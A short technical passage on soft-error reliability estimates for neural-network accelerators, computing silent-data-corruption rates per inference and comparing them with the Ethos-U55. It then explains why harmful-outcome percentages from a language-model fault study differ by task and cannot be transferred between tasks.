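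3. The Ethos-U55 study assumed 50 FIT per megabyte at 16 nanometres, or 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ FIT per bit. With this rate, the latches' SDC rate falls from 0.008 to about 0.0024 FIT.
4. If one inference takes 10 milliseconds, an assumed value, the formula gives about 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ SDCs per inference.

The result is far below the 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the partly protected Ethos-U55, but the U55 figure covers the whole accelerator, including its control logic. A fair comparison would use only the U55's MAC array. It would also need the real running times, because an inference of 100 milliseconds would make the result ten times as high.

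To convert a failure rate from one definition of failure to another, readers need the outcome counts for the same task. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests on a language model, 2.3% of changed answers were harmful for programming, compared with 59% for trivia. Applying the programming percentage to trivia would understate the harm by a factor of about 26.
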